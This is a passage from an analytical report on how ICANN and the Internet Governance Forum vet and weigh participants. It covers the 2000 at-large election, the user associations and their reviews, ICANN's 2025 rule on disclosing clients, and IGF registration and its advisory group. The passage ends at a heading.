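ICANN expected 5,000 to 10,000 members but received more than 158,000 applications. Its figures show how many people dropped out at each stage.

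| Region | Applied | Activated | Voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 787 | 321 | 130 |
| Asia, Australia and the Pacific | 93,782 | 38,397 | 17,745 |
| Europe | 35,942 | 23,519 | 11,309 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 6,486 | 3,571 | 1,402 |
| North America | 21,596 | 10,694 | 3,449 |
| Total | 158,593 | 76,502 | 34,035 |

Some of those who dropped out had probably lost interest, but others never received their PIN. Many letters came back undelivered, especially those sent to China, and ICANN had addressed them all in the Latin alphabet. A late surge of applications, mostly from Asia, also overwhelmed the server, and ICANN refused to extend the deadline. The checks therefore kept out an unknown number of honest voters.

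They probably did less to stop dishonest ones. The fullest account is the *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections* by the Carter Center, an American organisation that observes elections around the world. It explains that ICANN had to accept several members at one address because families share homes, so anyone with several email addresses could register more than once. Someone in Asia apparently registered people in batches and may also have voted for them. The report's author had sat on the committee that designed the election, so his judgement that the result was acceptable is weaker evidence than his admission that the voter list was "virtually impossible" to assess.

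Much of the turnout came from organised drives. In Germany, news coverage and internet activists encouraged people to register. In Japan, China, South Korea and Taiwan, the publicity seems to have come mainly from governments and, in one case, a company. A Japanese NGO later reported that a Japanese corporation and some government agencies had apparently sought registrations and votes for a Japanese candidate. ICANN's president complained that some recruiters had greatly exaggerated what ICANN does.

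These drives make it hard to say whom the winners represented, although organising voters is normal in an election and a candidate backed by a large employer can still be a good director. ICANN had tried to limit the influence of blocs. Candidates not backed by its nominating committee needed endorsements from 2% of their region's active members, or 20 people if that was more, and from at least two countries. But the rule applied only to getting on the ballot, so a bloc from one country could still decide the result.

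Electing one director per region also made votes very unequal. Africa's 130 voters chose one director, as did 17,745 voters in Asia and the Pacific, so an African vote had about 136 times the weight. Without regional seats, though, Africa would very probably have had no director. The election committee had expected a later worldwide vote for the remaining four user seats to restore some balance.

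That vote never took place. ICANN had promised that a study, due by mid-2001, would guide a permanent arrangement, but the arrangement it eventually adopted had no global ballot. The weak voter list is one likely reason. The Carter Center warned that ICANN would need much stronger checks as the stakes rose and the electorate grew, perhaps into the millions. Registration had already caused ICANN financial problems, and better checks would have cost more. *Review of the ICANN At-Large Community* (Mackenzie, Thorne and colleagues, 2017) attributes the users' loss of power mainly to the rise of better-resourced groups, including domain name companies and trademark owners. Both explanations could be true, since a flawed election would have given those groups a respectable reason to oppose another one.

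### Associations in place of voters

ICANN's new system has three levels. The lowest consists of At-Large Structures, local associations of internet users such as consumer groups, computer clubs and chapters of the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes internet access and standards. The associations in each of ICANN's five regions form a regional organisation. The top level is the 15-member At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC). Each regional organisation appoints two members, and ICANN's nominating committee adds one from each region.

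ALAC comments on ICANN's draft policies and can advise the board. The user community also selects one voting director, though it was once meant to have nine. This director doesn't strictly represent users, because ICANN's bylaws require directors to act in ICANN's interests, not those of whoever selected them.

ICANN's *At-Large Structure De-accreditation Workspace* sets out the older accreditation rules, which mostly concern an association's constituency. An association must pass on news about ICANN to its members, give them a way to discuss it online, and involve them in ICANN's policy work. People from its own region must predominate, so that a group directed from elsewhere can't take a seat meant for local users. It must also publish its aims, leaders, contacts and a description of its members, which helps outsiders check that it exists.

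The only funding requirement is that an association support itself without ICANN's money. This stops ICANN from gaining influence over its critics by funding them, but it doesn't limit what a domain name company may give.

ICANN's staff then carry out due diligence. Under the rules, they "could" ask for references, interview the applicant's contacts, verify its general sources of funding and require it to show who its individual members are. ECOSOC does nothing as thorough. But these steps are optional, so the depth of the check depends on the staff.

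Next, the associations already in the region comment on the application, anonymously if they wish. The regional organisation turns the comments into a recommendation, which takes effect unless an ALAC member asks for a vote. If it makes no recommendation, ALAC decides by simple majority. ALAC can remove an association with two thirds of the votes cast, but must first warn it and hear its reply. Accreditation should take no more than 90 days, whereas some NGOs have spent years in ECOSOC's queue.

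Neighbouring associations are well placed to know whether an applicant is real. But they also compete with the applicant for votes, posts and travel money, and anonymity lets them object without being held accountable. Mackenzie and colleagues warned that regional leaders could take control of a procedure with so many stages. Established members at ICANN could hold up a newcomer, as a hostile government can at ECOSOC.

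Mackenzie and colleagues report that ICANN accredits Internet Society chapters faster than other applicants because the Internet Society has already approved them. ICANN thus relies on another body's check, much as the OECD does with its umbrella bodies.

### An outside review

ICANN's bylaws require periodic outside reviews of its constituent groups, and in 2016 the Paris consultancy ITEMS International began a review of the user community. Mackenzie and colleagues interviewed more than 100 people, mainly at two ICANN meetings and four other internet events. Their survey, in English, French and Spanish, drew 242 complete responses from 74 countries. People who had given up on ICANN were unlikely to be at the meetings or on the mailing lists, so the results probably understate how hard it is to participate.

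There were 211 accredited associations in December 2016: 53 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 46 in Asia and the Pacific, 45 in Africa, 38 in Europe and 29 in North America. The reviewers considered a significant proportion inactive. An audit in North America suggested that removing inactive associations could cut that region's total by a quarter. Seventy of the 211 were Internet Society chapters. Regional leaders rated the activity of 67 of these chapters and described 25 as barely active or inactive. The ratings are only a rough guide because leaders may have applied different standards, and some had an interest in making their region look active.

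Only 4% of respondents from the user community "absolutely" agreed that the associations truly represented users' opinions worldwide, and half disagreed. Among ICANN's directors and members of its other groups, about three quarters disagreed. Asked to pick the best of five descriptions of the community, 30% of its own members and 58% of the others chose the one in which associations and individual members "mainly act in their own interests". The reviewers took no position on this answer, because an association may pursue its own interests and still help users.

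People in other parts of ICANN also pointed out that ALAC's leaders could produce a firm position at very short notice. ICANN normally allows 40 days for comments on a draft. A committee that answers within a few days can't have asked local associations, which would have had to ask their own members. A quick answer may still be good advice, but it comes from a few experienced volunteers, who should present it as their own.

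The reviewers' most disputed finding concerned the leaders. Many respondents said the same few people moved from one post to another, which the reviewers compared to musical chairs. One ICANN participant could think of only "a handful" of leaders in more than ten years. The draft report supports this with quotations, but a count of office-holders over the years would have been much better evidence.

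Individuals also faced obstacles. To participate fully in policy work, a user generally had to either belong to an accredited association or found one and go through a nine-step procedure. Three of the five regions admitted individuals, but few had joined. Only 14% of respondents said individual users could take part without difficulty. One respondent noted that it was easier for an unaffiliated person to join ICANN's policy working groups directly than to join the body set up for users.

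The reviewers proposed an "Empowered Membership Model" to replace much of this system. Any user could become a member and vote for leaders without joining an association. Leaders would have strict term limits, and the regional organisations' leaders would also serve on ALAC. These organisations would focus on recruiting and mentoring newcomers.

### The reply, and new criteria in 2020

The user community responded in September 2017 with ALAC's *At-Large Review Recommendations Feasibility Assessment & Implementation Plan*. It supported eight of the 16 main recommendations, some with reservations, and rejected the other eight, including the membership model. ALAC agreed that individuals should be able to join without an association, and said all five regions would soon allow it. It would very likely have accepted that change by itself. But it objected to combining the regional and committee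 posts, which it thought would create an unrealistic workload for volunteers, and to choosing some leaders by lot.

ALAC's strongest argument was that direct membership, even with more individual members, would not necessarily represent billions of users any better than associations do. The 2000 election supports this, since only 34,035 of hundreds of millions of users voted, and organised drives had recruited many of the voters. ALAC also doubted that a vote would attract people to work that is technical, slow and mostly in English.

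ALAC was less convincing about leadership. It said it had data showing that the leadership did change, and that the criticism was a matter of perception. Three years later, 12 of the 21 members of a working party on the associations were current or former regional leaders or ALAC members. A group revising complicated rules would naturally include experienced people, but its membership was also consistent with the critics' complaint.

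The working party met 29 times and set out its proposals in ICANN's *ALS Mobilization Working Party Report* (2020). It conceded, as ALAC's reply had not, that in many associations only the official representatives had any contact with ICANN, and other members "might not even know about ICANN". In Montanaro's terms, such an association has hardly any authorising constituency, since its members can't approve or correct a position they have never heard of.

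Under the proposals, associations would have to forward regular updates to their members or give ICANN an address for reaching them. Every two years they would report their leaders, representatives, approximate membership and how they pass on information. They would also confirm that their leaders knew about the link with ICANN. This is a useful check, because one enthusiast could otherwise represent an association for years without its knowledge. It would be stronger if staff asked the leaders directly, since a representative acting alone would probably fill in the form.

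Representatives would also have to declare any posts they held elsewhere in ICANN, so that a leader of a domain sellers' group couldn't speak for users without disclosing that role. A separate ICANN rule covers disclosure of clients.

The working party set no minimum size, but an association should have members besides its leaders and representatives. It also decided not to expect associations to vote or to produce active volunteers. An association could therefore keep its place by forwarding emails and filing a short form. ICANN could remove one that failed to do even this, but staff would normally have to try to contact it for at least four months, and twice as many ALAC members would have to vote for removal as against. Staff could act sooner if they learned that the association no longer existed. The hijacked NGOs in Geneva suggest that it is worth checking every time whether an association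 still exists.

The proposed checks were weaker than the old ones in one respect. The listed due diligence steps no longer included verifying sources of funding or having applicants show who their members are, although staff could still ask. If the invented Global Alliance of Small AI Developers re-formed as a club of individual programmers, it could report its leaders, forward ICANN's emails and pass every listed check without anyone learning that one company paid 80% of its costs.

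Outsiders cannot easily tell how many inactive associations ICANN has removed. Only people with an account, which they have to request from staff, can see the details on the removals page. Publishing a list of names, dates and reasons would take little work and would show whether the rules have any effect.

### Ten members or ten thousand

Associations of very different sizes belong to the same regional organisations. Each region has its own rules, but if a region with 29 associations, as North America had in 2016, gave each one a single vote, an association with ten members and one with 10,000 would each hold 3.4% of the votes. The smaller association would have 1,000 times as much influence per member.

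Small associations could also outvote large ones. In a region with 53 associations, such as Latin America and the Caribbean, 27 form a majority. If those 27 had ten members each and the other 26 had 10,000 each, associations with 270 members in total would outvote associations with 260,000. A company that wanted to control the region could set up 27 tiny clubs much more cheaply than it could persuade one large consumer group.

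Associations also have unequal weight because each region appoints two ALAC members, however many associations it has. In 2016, an association in North America had about 1.8 times the weight of one in Latin America and the Caribbean.

Weighting votes by membership would correct these ratios, but associations supply their own membership figures, so a region that gave more votes to larger associations would reward those that inflated their lists. The 10,000 may also include thousands who joined for some other reason and don't know that the association takes part in ICANN.

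One compromise is to weight votes by the square root of membership. The small association would have about 3.2 votes and the large one 100, and an association that wanted to double its votes would have to claim four times as many members. An association could still gain votes by inflating its membership, but it would gain fewer. A better basis might be the number of members who took part in deciding the association's position. A forum would have reason to ask for that number because it is probably small for most associations. A forum on AI that admitted associations of users or workers would face the same choice, and it could settle the voting rule more easily before any of them had votes to lose.

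### Who finds ICANN legitimate

Besides counting votes, one can judge whether ICANN's arrangements are fair by asking people whether they trust it. *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN* (Jongen and Scholte, 2021) treats legitimacy as a belief that an institution has the right to govern and does so properly, without judging whether people ought to hold that belief. Between October 2018 and July 2019, Jongen, Scholte and their colleagues interviewed 529 people: all 30 board members from 2015 to 2018, 132 staff, 305 participants in ICANN's policy work, and 62 people active in internet governance but not in ICANN.

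Interviewees rated their confidence in ICANN from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high). Staff averaged 3.11, the board 3.00, participants 2.45 and informed outsiders 2.18. The groups further from ICANN's centre had less confidence in it, but even the outsiders averaged slightly above "moderate".

The researchers had expected groups with less influence to trust ICANN less, but found little sign of it. Women and men gave almost the same average score. Participants from Asia, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa gave somewhat higher scores than Europeans and North Americans, who dominate the meetings. Civil society participants were among the least confident, at 2.39, but the differences between the main types of participant were too small to be statistically reliable. The results don't show what members of the user associations thought, because the researchers grouped people by broad sector.

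Jongen and Scholte suggest that ICANN's spending since 2012 to support participants from underrepresented regions may explain the higher scores there. The scores could also reflect who was available to interview, since the people who most resented their lack of influence may have stopped attending.

A parallel survey covered 860 political, business, media, academic and civil society leaders in six countries and in international organisations. Those with an opinion gave ICANN an average of 1.7 out of 3, fifth among 14 global institutions and ahead of the World Bank. But almost half said they didn't know or gave no answer.

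The researchers didn't survey the general public, because too few people have heard of ICANN. They note that participants in the user associations choose themselves and have little systematic contact with the wider public. Most internet users are free to reject ALAC's claim to act in their interests, but so few know about the claim that their silence can't count as acceptance in Saward's sense.

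## ICANN's rule on disclosing clients

People who belong to no user association can still join the working groups that draft ICANN's policies. The Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) runs the groups that write rules for generic domain endings such as .com and .org. Their members include trademark lawyers, academics, consultants, and staff of the registries that operate the endings and the registrars that sell names to the public. The GNSO admits these volunteers without vetting them and asks each for a statement of interest, a public declaration of employers, clients and other ties relevant to the discussion.

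The form asks whether volunteers represent anybody else, paid or unpaid. For years, those who did could withhold the name by saying that professional ethical obligations prevented them from giving it. *ICANN slaps open-mic ban on conflicted lawyers* (Murphy, 2025) and earlier reports on the domain name industry trace the dispute over this exemption, which seems to have existed mainly for American lawyers in private practice.

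Undisclosed clients matter in these groups because the groups' rules govern how companies may sell and manage domain names. A lawyer who argues for postponing new domain endings might be working for a company that would lose business to them, and colleagues who didn't know this could mistake the lawyer for a neutral expert. A registry could also have an employee in a group and ask a consultant to join, so that one company looked like two independent participants. Before ICANN's directors approve a proposal, they need to know whose interests shaped it so they can judge whether they have a conflict of interest themselves.

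### The failed reform of 2023

In 2023 a GNSO committee proposed an updated form that kept the exemption. The half of the GNSO Council that represents business users, trademark owners and non-commercial groups approved it unanimously. The other half, which represents registries and registrars, voted it down that October because it did not go far enough. The old form, with its exemption, therefore stayed in use.

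The committee had examined 351 statements from two large working groups and reported that at most 0.03% of members used the exemption. This must be an error, because one person would be about 0.3%, and Murphy took the figure to mean one person. Opponents of a stricter rule could fairly ask what problem it would solve, but the committee could count only people who openly claimed the exemption. It would have missed a consultant who had a client but answered that they represented nobody.

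Governments pressed for disclosure through their advisory committee at ICANN. In March 2024 the committee's Swiss member, Jorge Cancio, said that even ten people in 1,000 withholding their clients' names "already tarnishes the whole of the system". A British colleague asked the GNSO to settle the question before ministers came to ICANN's meeting in Kigali that June. In October ICANN (2024) published a draft code of conduct for all its groups, which would bar participants from work on any issue where they could not name the client they represented.

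### The lawyers' objection

ICANN received fifteen comments on the draft. Four opposed some or all of it, according to ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2025). These came from the Business Constituency (which represents companies that use domain names), the Intellectual Property Constituency, the International Trademark Association and one individual.

In its *Comment on Community Participant Code of Conduct on SOIs* (2024), the ICANN Business Constituency refused to support any rule that would make lawyers break any legal duty to keep a client's identity secret. Disclosure could also reveal business plans. Murphy gives the example of a lawyer for Coca-Cola, whose statement of interest might alert Pepsi to a coming application for .coke. The constituency proposed that participants describe their interest without naming the client, and that groups judge comments on merit instead of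 the speaker's motives.

The Intellectual Property Constituency went further and argued that compulsory disclosure would violate clients' human right to be represented by counsel. The trademark association said that lawyers had no duty to disclose clients because ICANN is not a court. The association's point weakens the human rights argument, because the right to counsel mainly protects people in legal proceedings.

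Registries, registrars and the governments' committee supported the draft, though they wanted clearer enforcement. They had less to lose than the lawyers, since ICANN's contractors are publicly known and governments attend under their own names. The Non-Commercial Stakeholder Group, which has no such advantage, also supported the rule and called it "something we badly need". The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, whose members include web hosts and data centres as well as registries, asked for consistent enforcement, training and regular reviews. The user community's committee, ALAC, wanted protection for whistleblowers and a longer list of disclosures, including family interests, gifts and financial ties from the previous two years.

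In its May 2025 redraft, ICANN rejected the lawyers' main demand. ICANN (2025) explained in an accompanying note that it did not yet have enough information to define exceptions, though some might emerge with experience. It accepted that lawyers have duties to their clients, but held that these do not override other participants' need to know who is trying to influence the work. It also extended the rule on silence to people speaking at its public sessions.

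The Business Constituency returned to the subject in July with its *Comment on Updated ICANN Community Participant Code of Conduct Concerning SOIs* (2025). It welcomed the redraft overall, but accused ICANN of violating centuries of established law on lawyers' duties and warned that the groups would lose legal expertise. The Registries Stakeholder Group (2025) supported the text as it stood and asked ICANN to bring it into force before its autumn meeting.

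ICANN has the stronger argument. The code does not require lawyers to breach confidentiality, and a client can release its lawyer from that duty. Clients can still choose whether to be identified, as the Intellectual Property Constituency itself proposed, but a client that stays secret gives up its influence on that issue. Some expertise may be lost, though probably not much if only one person in 351 was using the exemption, and lawyers without secret clients can explain the law equally well.

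Judging comments on merit works for a legal argument, which anyone can check. It works less well when a consultant reports how small registries will react to a rule, or when a chair tries to work out how many independent parties agree. The Coca-Cola example is the hardest to answer, because a company may have both an honest reason for secrecy and a strong interest in the rules. But that reason lapses once the company's application becomes public.

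### What the code requires

ICANN (2025) adopted the *Community Participant Code of Conduct Concerning Statements of Interest* on 14 September. Participants must disclose family ties, employment, agreements to represent others (including unpaid ones), contracts, shareholdings above a trivial amount, and any similar relationship that affects their participation. A general statement covers their usual ties. If they represent different clients on different issues, they may also need a separate statement for each. People who speak at an open session or submit a public comment without a statement on file should give their name, affiliation and anyone they represent.

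ICANN bars participants who cannot disclose an interest from taking part in its processes, or speaking at its sessions, on the issue it concerns. The rule covers confidential business projects as well as clients. For example, a company secretly seeking a patent on a method that a policy might require must either reveal its claim or keep its people out of work on that policy.

Lawyers who only monitor ICANN for a client, by attending open meetings and reading the mailing lists, do not have to disclose anything. They must name the client once they post to a list, comment or join a working group. This lets confidential clients stay informed, but it also leaves a gap, because a lawyer can sit silently through a session and then talk to members informally without naming the client.

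Representatives of a trade association must make available a list of its member companies and information about its funding, and should name any members that specifically fund or direct its work at ICANN. Researchers must disclose work that their participation supports and who pays for that work. After the May draft, ICANN added a passage covering registries that support civil society participants, a tie that other members might not expect.

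The chairs of ICANN's groups enforce the code. They can warn people or briefly remove them from a discussion, and penalties can go as far as a ban from ICANN. Anyone who complains must first go to the chair and explain the basis of the allegation. The ombuds, who handles complaints of unfair treatment at ICANN, cannot investigate breaches but can hear claims that a chair enforced the code unfairly.

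### Which objections the final text meets

| Request | Who made it | Adopted code |
|---|---|---|
| Let lawyers keep clients' names secret | Business, trademark and intellectual property groups | Only if they stay silent on the issue |
| Accept a description of the interest in place of a name | Business Constituency | No |
| Spare governments from listing everyone who lobbies them | Intellectual Property Constituency | Yes |
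| Protect trade associations' membership lists | Trademark association | For individual people, but not for companies |
| Cover civil society groups that businesses fund | Business Constituency | Yes |
| Allow appeals and confidential reporting | Business Constituency | Only through the ombuds, who hears claims of unfairness |
| Provide for a chair who breaks the code or won't enforce it | Registrars | No |
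| Review the code after one year | Two domain name companies | No, reviews must be at least two years apart |

ICANN dealt well with objections about what people must disclose. The exemption for governments is reasonable because their own countries' lobbying laws may apply, though many countries have weak laws or none. The remaining weaknesses mostly concern enforcement, and some of the code's supporters had pointed them out a year earlier. Without confidential reporting, a junior member who suspects a well-known consultant of breaking the rule has to tell a chair who may have worked with that consultant for years.

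### The code in 2026

The new rules soon had a practical test in 2026, when ICANN opened its first round of applications for new generic domain endings since 2012. A standing GNSO team called SPIRT considers problems that arise during the round, so any member with a client among the applicants could benefit from its advice.

Before the team formed, GNSO councillor Aikman-Scalese warned that its charter, as she remembered it, required members to name their clients, and that some volunteers might withdraw when they found out. Staff replied that the sign-up process included the required statement. Aikman-Scalese (2025) answered in *Call for Volunteers for the SPIRT* that at least one person had signed up without being asked for one, though she understood that staff had since corrected the process.

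In February, Chen (2026), in *Update SOI/SOP and Issue Consideration Process*, reminded members to disclose by the 26th any association with an application. Staff would make those who missed the deadline observers until they complied. This is the closest thing to a sanction in the public record, though it rests on the team's own charter and it is unclear whether staff demoted anyone. Chen's sample wording was milder than the councillor had expected, because the member declares an affiliation with "a potential new gTLD applicant" without naming one. The Business Constituency had asked for roughly this, and ICANN had refused.

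Individual statements vary in detail. *Jeffrey J. Neuman SOI* discloses that Neuman chairs the team, that he has clients who applied in the 2026 round, and that he gave the team a fuller statement. The public form therefore shows that the chair has a stake in the round, but not which applications it concerns. *Susan Payne SOI* names Microsoft and Citi as the companies Payne represents among the registries, and describes her employer's other clients as a group. That seems to be enough detail if she doesn't speak for those other clients at ICANN.

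The ccNSO (2026), which brings together the managers of country endings such as .de, revised its guideline in April to cover family ties and add the rule on non-participation. Its groups now ask for updates at every session, and ALAC's groups do so at most meetings. Staff remind speakers of the code at the start of ICANN's public forum (2026).

Keeping the statements current has proved harder. Former ICANN director Palage (2026) reports in *Statement of Interest* that his own ALAC statement was blank in May and that he could find none for several people on recent user community calls. He calls the process "inherently gameable" but an improvement. In March he asked ICANN where its own contractors should file statements, since no register seemed to cover them, and he had no answer by early May.

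ICANN's *Board Engagement with the Community* (2026) records a public session on 21 May at which the board asked how the code was working. Eight months after the code was adopted, nobody who spoke mentioned a complaint or a sanction. This could mean that people were complying, or that nobody was checking. Claire Craig, speaking for the user community, said that chairs should enforce the code but not act as investigators, and asked who would deal with a chair whose own affiliation was in doubt. She also wanted a standard minimum form, because participants in several groups have to keep several statements up to date.

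Avri Doria, a consultant, raised a case the code doesn't settle. Consultants are always looking for work, and may say what a possible employer wants to hear while negotiating a contract they can't reveal. Greg DiBiase, who led the session for the board, thought disclosure depended on whom people represent, "not who do you want to represent", but promised to consider the case. His reading is workable, since few people would disclose every job they are seeking, but it also means a company can benefit from a consultant's support before it pays anything.

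### What a statement cannot reveal

Nobody at ICANN routinely checks whether a statement is true. Complaints must include an explanation, so the person complaining must already have evidence that the statement is false, and the chair who receives the complaint has no power to demand contracts or bank records. The OECD advises governments to have both the payer and the recipient report, and doing the same would help ICANN. It could require the registries and registrars it has contracts with to list the participants they pay. At present the code only encourages companies with several representatives to confirm that each has made full disclosure.

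In *IFR2 Recommendations Approval By ICANN Board*, a mailing-list discussion that Samuels started, Alejandro Pisanty described another kind of hidden influence, in which a government that already has a seat on its own committee might hire a consultant to gain a foothold among users or in a working group. The code requires the consultant to disclose this, but the government and the consultant may be the only ones who know about the contract.

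An honest statement can also leave out the real funder. If the invented Global Alliance of Small AI Developers sent an employee to an ICANN group, the employee would have to provide information about the alliance's funding, which would probably reveal the company that pays 80% of its budget. This requirement goes further than the climate talks' question about the immediate source of funds. But the rule on associations would not clearly apply to an employee of a charity or a think tank. That person might name the employer but not a large donor to it, either because they sincerely believed the donation had nothing to do with domain names or because they did not know about it.

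The form also reveals little about whether the named organisation has a constituency. A participant could truthfully name an employer that has a website and a director but no members. ICANN's checks on user associations would not catch this, because working group volunteers need not come from such an association.

Participants may also give false names. Some remote participants in ICANN's public forum in March 2024 had left no trace online, and Murphy suspected that they were using pseudonyms. They attacked a new requirement to file statements at the Universal Acceptance Steering Group, a body that ICANN funds. Real people objected to it too. Roberto Gaetano, another former director, recalled in reply to Palage that the group had expelled him and others who refused to complete its form when two sets of statements already existed. The GNSO's form asks for a name and country of residence but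 does not require proof of either.

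## The Internet Governance Forum: an open door and a selected committee

ICANN wants to know who its volunteers' clients are because the volunteers help write its rules. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN meeting on internet policy, makes no binding decisions and admits almost anyone who registers. But the UN appoints the committee that plans the programme, and that committee chooses the sessions.

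### The summit that checked everyone

The forum grew out of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which the UN held in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. WSIS's *Arrangements for accreditation* (2002) generally admitted NGOs with ECOSOC status. Other NGOs could apply, as could individual companies, which ECOSOC still excludes. Applicants had to send their constitution, a description of their members, the nationalities of their governing body, and annual reports listing their funding sources. The summit's secretariat recommended which applicants to accredit, and governments decided.

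Accreditation gave observers modest rights. In February 2003, they had 30 minutes a day to address the committee on content (Samassékou, 2003, *Report on the Preparatory Process for the First Phase of the Summit*). In December, governments excluded them from the working group that settled the last disputes.

The best-known refusal concerned Human Rights in China, a New York group that Chinese scientists and scholars founded in 1989. It first applied in 2002. *Human Rights at the Information Society Summit* (Capdevila, 2005) reports two points made by the summit's executive director, Charles Geiger: the group's accounts mentioned unnamed "other generous donors", and it had acknowledged government money in an earlier application to another UN conference. The summit's rules told applicants to list government money but did not tell them to refuse it. The group sent an auditor's letter confirming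 that it had received no direct government contributions. But it would not name some individual donors because it feared they might be intimidated, according to a draft protest statement that Marzouki (2005) circulated in *HRIC denial of accreditation*.

In September 2005 the United States moved to accredit the group anyway. China objected to any discussion of organisations that the secretariat had not recommended, and governments supported the objection by 52 votes to 35, with 35 abstentions. The secretariat had asked a fair question about who funded the group, but the answer could have endangered the donors, because the government most likely to threaten them was taking part in the meeting. The auditor's letter suggests a compromise in which an independent person sees the names and tells the forum only whether a government or company dominates the list.

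Reporters Without Borders lost its place for a different reason, a penalty for a protest at another UN body. In March 2003 its activists threw leaflets into a UN hall to protest against Libya's election as chair of the Commission on Human Rights, and ECOSOC suspended its status for a year (Panganiban 2003, *a view on the denial of accreditation of Rapporteurs Sans Frontieres*). The summit then excluded it for "administrative reasons", according to EDRi's *Reporters sans frontieres banned from WSIS* (2003).

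Marzouki's draft called on the summit to publish all applications, make governments give reasons for their objections, and list every refusal with its grounds. These safeguards would have exposed political refusals but not necessarily prevented them. Mail & Guardian's *Chinese organisation denied accreditation suspects govt interference* (2003) reported that Human Rights in China reached the 2003 Geneva summit despite being refused accreditation.

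### What registration asks for

Governments could not agree in Geneva on who should manage the internet. In the Tunis Agenda of 2005, WSIS instead asked the UN Secretary-General to convene a forum for discussion, with no oversight role or binding powers, and to invite all stakeholders to its inaugural meeting. WSIS (2006) then announced that its secretariat could not process new accreditation requests, and that any entity with a stake in the subject could attend the open follow-up meetings. When registration opened for the first IGF, in Athens, Akplogan (2006) promised "no special accreditation" in a notice titled *IGF registration is open*.

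Little has changed for the 2026 meeting, in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December. Participants create a UN account, fill in a form and upload a photograph, according to the Internet Governance Forum's registration page. Once staff approve the registration, those attending in person show a code and photo identification from a UN member state. As worded, this rule would keep anyone whose only identification is from Taiwan out of the venue. The forum publishes participants' names and affiliations if they consent.

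The identity check establishes that a person is real, which is more than ICANN's working groups require, but it answers none of the four questions about the organisation. Only journalists have to prove their professional status. Participants who name an employer need no letter from it, and the instructions do not mention donors or members. If the invented Global Alliance of Small AI Developers sent its employee to Nairobi, the public list would show the alliance's name beside a real person's, and readers might assume that somebody had checked the alliance.

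Open registration is a choice, since the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, still requires accreditation to attend its own yearly WSIS Forum in person.

### Who attends

The latest meeting took place in Lillestrøm, Norway, in June 2025. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 Participation and Programme Statistics* (2025), 3,435 people came to the venue and more than 6,000 took part online. These figures add up to more than the 8,833 registrations, so some people were probably counted twice.

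The table compares attendance there with attendance at the previous meeting, in Riyadh, using the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2024 Participation and Programme Statistics* (2024). It also shows the committee that planned the Nairobi programme, using the Forum's *The Multistakeholder Advisory Group, 2026*. It leaves out the press and intergovernmental organisations.

| Group | Riyadh 2024 | Lillestrøm 2025 | Advisory group 2026 |
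|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 48% | 27% | 13 of 40 |
| Civil society | 12% | 32% | 9 |
| Private sector | 25% | 19% | 9 |
| Technical community | 7% | 15% | 9 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 50% | 16% | 9 |
| Western Europe and others | 16% | 50% | 9 |
| Africa | 11% | 14% | 9 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2% | 9% | 9 |
| Eastern Europe | 4% | 5% | 4 |

The forum published two sets of figures for 2025. Its text puts governments at 35% and the western group, which includes the United States, at 63%. The table uses the lower figures from the forum's charts, because only those match the changes since 2024 that the forum reported.

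Attendance depends heavily on where the meeting is held. When the forum moved from Saudi Arabia to Norway, the western share of participants at least tripled and the government share fell. The trade publication BTW Media reports in *Riyadh's 10,143 Participants and the Mandate They Did Not Create* that 64% of participants in Riyadh were newcomers, mostly from the host country and its region. In Norway, 36% were newcomers. Participants are therefore a poor sample of internet users, and over 70% of them came from developed countries in 2025. The forum partly offset this with 33 remote hubs, two thirds of them in Africa.

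### Who plans the programme

The Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG) proposes the forum's themes, selects workshops and coordinates panels, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *MAG Terms of Reference*. It decides by rough consensus. The 2025 programme had 262 sessions, of which 52 were workshops. For 2026, the group chose four policy networks, one of them on AI, to work between the yearly meetings. It chose them from more than 60 proposals, or about one in 15, according to the forum's *IGF MAG Approves Four Policy Networks for 2026*. Getting a proposal accepted is therefore much harder than taking part in the forum.

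Anyone may nominate a candidate for the group, including themselves. The nomination form determines each candidate's category, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *MAG Renewal FAQs*. The UN Secretary-General appoints the members. Governments may have up to 40% of the seats, and the other three sectors share the rest equally. Members serve one-year terms, normally for no more than three years in a row. Countries that have seldom had a member get an advantage because membership has been uneven. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF MAG Renewal 2026* reports that Americans had served 19 tenures and Chinese members 16, while 21 African countries had never had a member. One of the 21, Mauritania, gained a seat in 2026.

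The quotas depend on labels that fit some members loosely. The Internet Governance Forum's *MAG 2026 Members* lists an employee of Nominet, which runs the .uk domain, under the technical community, but lists the head of SVNet, which runs El Salvador's .sv, under the private sector. The member from Mauritania is listed under government but works for the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, an international foundation. Alan Ramírez García appeared under government in the renewal guidance and now appears under the technical community, which is probably why the member list has 12 government members and the forum's chart shows 13. He and a member from another country both work for LACNIC, Latin America's registry of internet addresses, so one employer has two of the 40 seats even though the group is balanced by country.

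These overlaps are mostly innocent, since people change jobs and a registry can reasonably count as a business or a technical body. But the label does not identify whom a member speaks for. According to the forum's FAQs, members serve in a personal capacity and also "represent the interests of the entire stakeholder group". BTW Media's *The Multistakeholder Advisory Group's Appointment Chain* points out that civil society and business have no global register or electorate through which they could have chosen these members. The technical community comes closest to a collective choice, because its organisations run a nominating committee, which Desiree (2023) chaired. But the Secretary-General can ignore the committee's recommendations.

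### The Leadership Panel and the national forums

In 2022 the Secretary-General added a Leadership Panel of prominent people, who highlight the forum's discussions and possible follow-up. According to Scoop's *Secretary-General Appoints Internet Governance Forum Leadership Panel*, ten members, at the level of ministers and senior executives, came through an open call. Five others hold seats because of their office: one from each of the previous, current and next host countries, the advisory group's chair and the Secretary-General's technology envoy. The panel doesn't speak for the forum's participants, but a message it carries to a ministers' meeting could easily be mistaken for theirs.

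More than 170 national, regional and youth forums use the IGF name. To gain recognition, their organisers must keep the forum open and non-commercial, form a committee from several stakeholder groups and report on their meetings. These conditions cover which sectors the organisers come from, but not who funds the forum or whether the country's public has heard of it. Recognition has some value beyond the name, because the 2026 selection for the advisory group gave weight to experience with such forums, and the founder of Ethiopia's youth IGF holds a seat.

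### Complaints of capture

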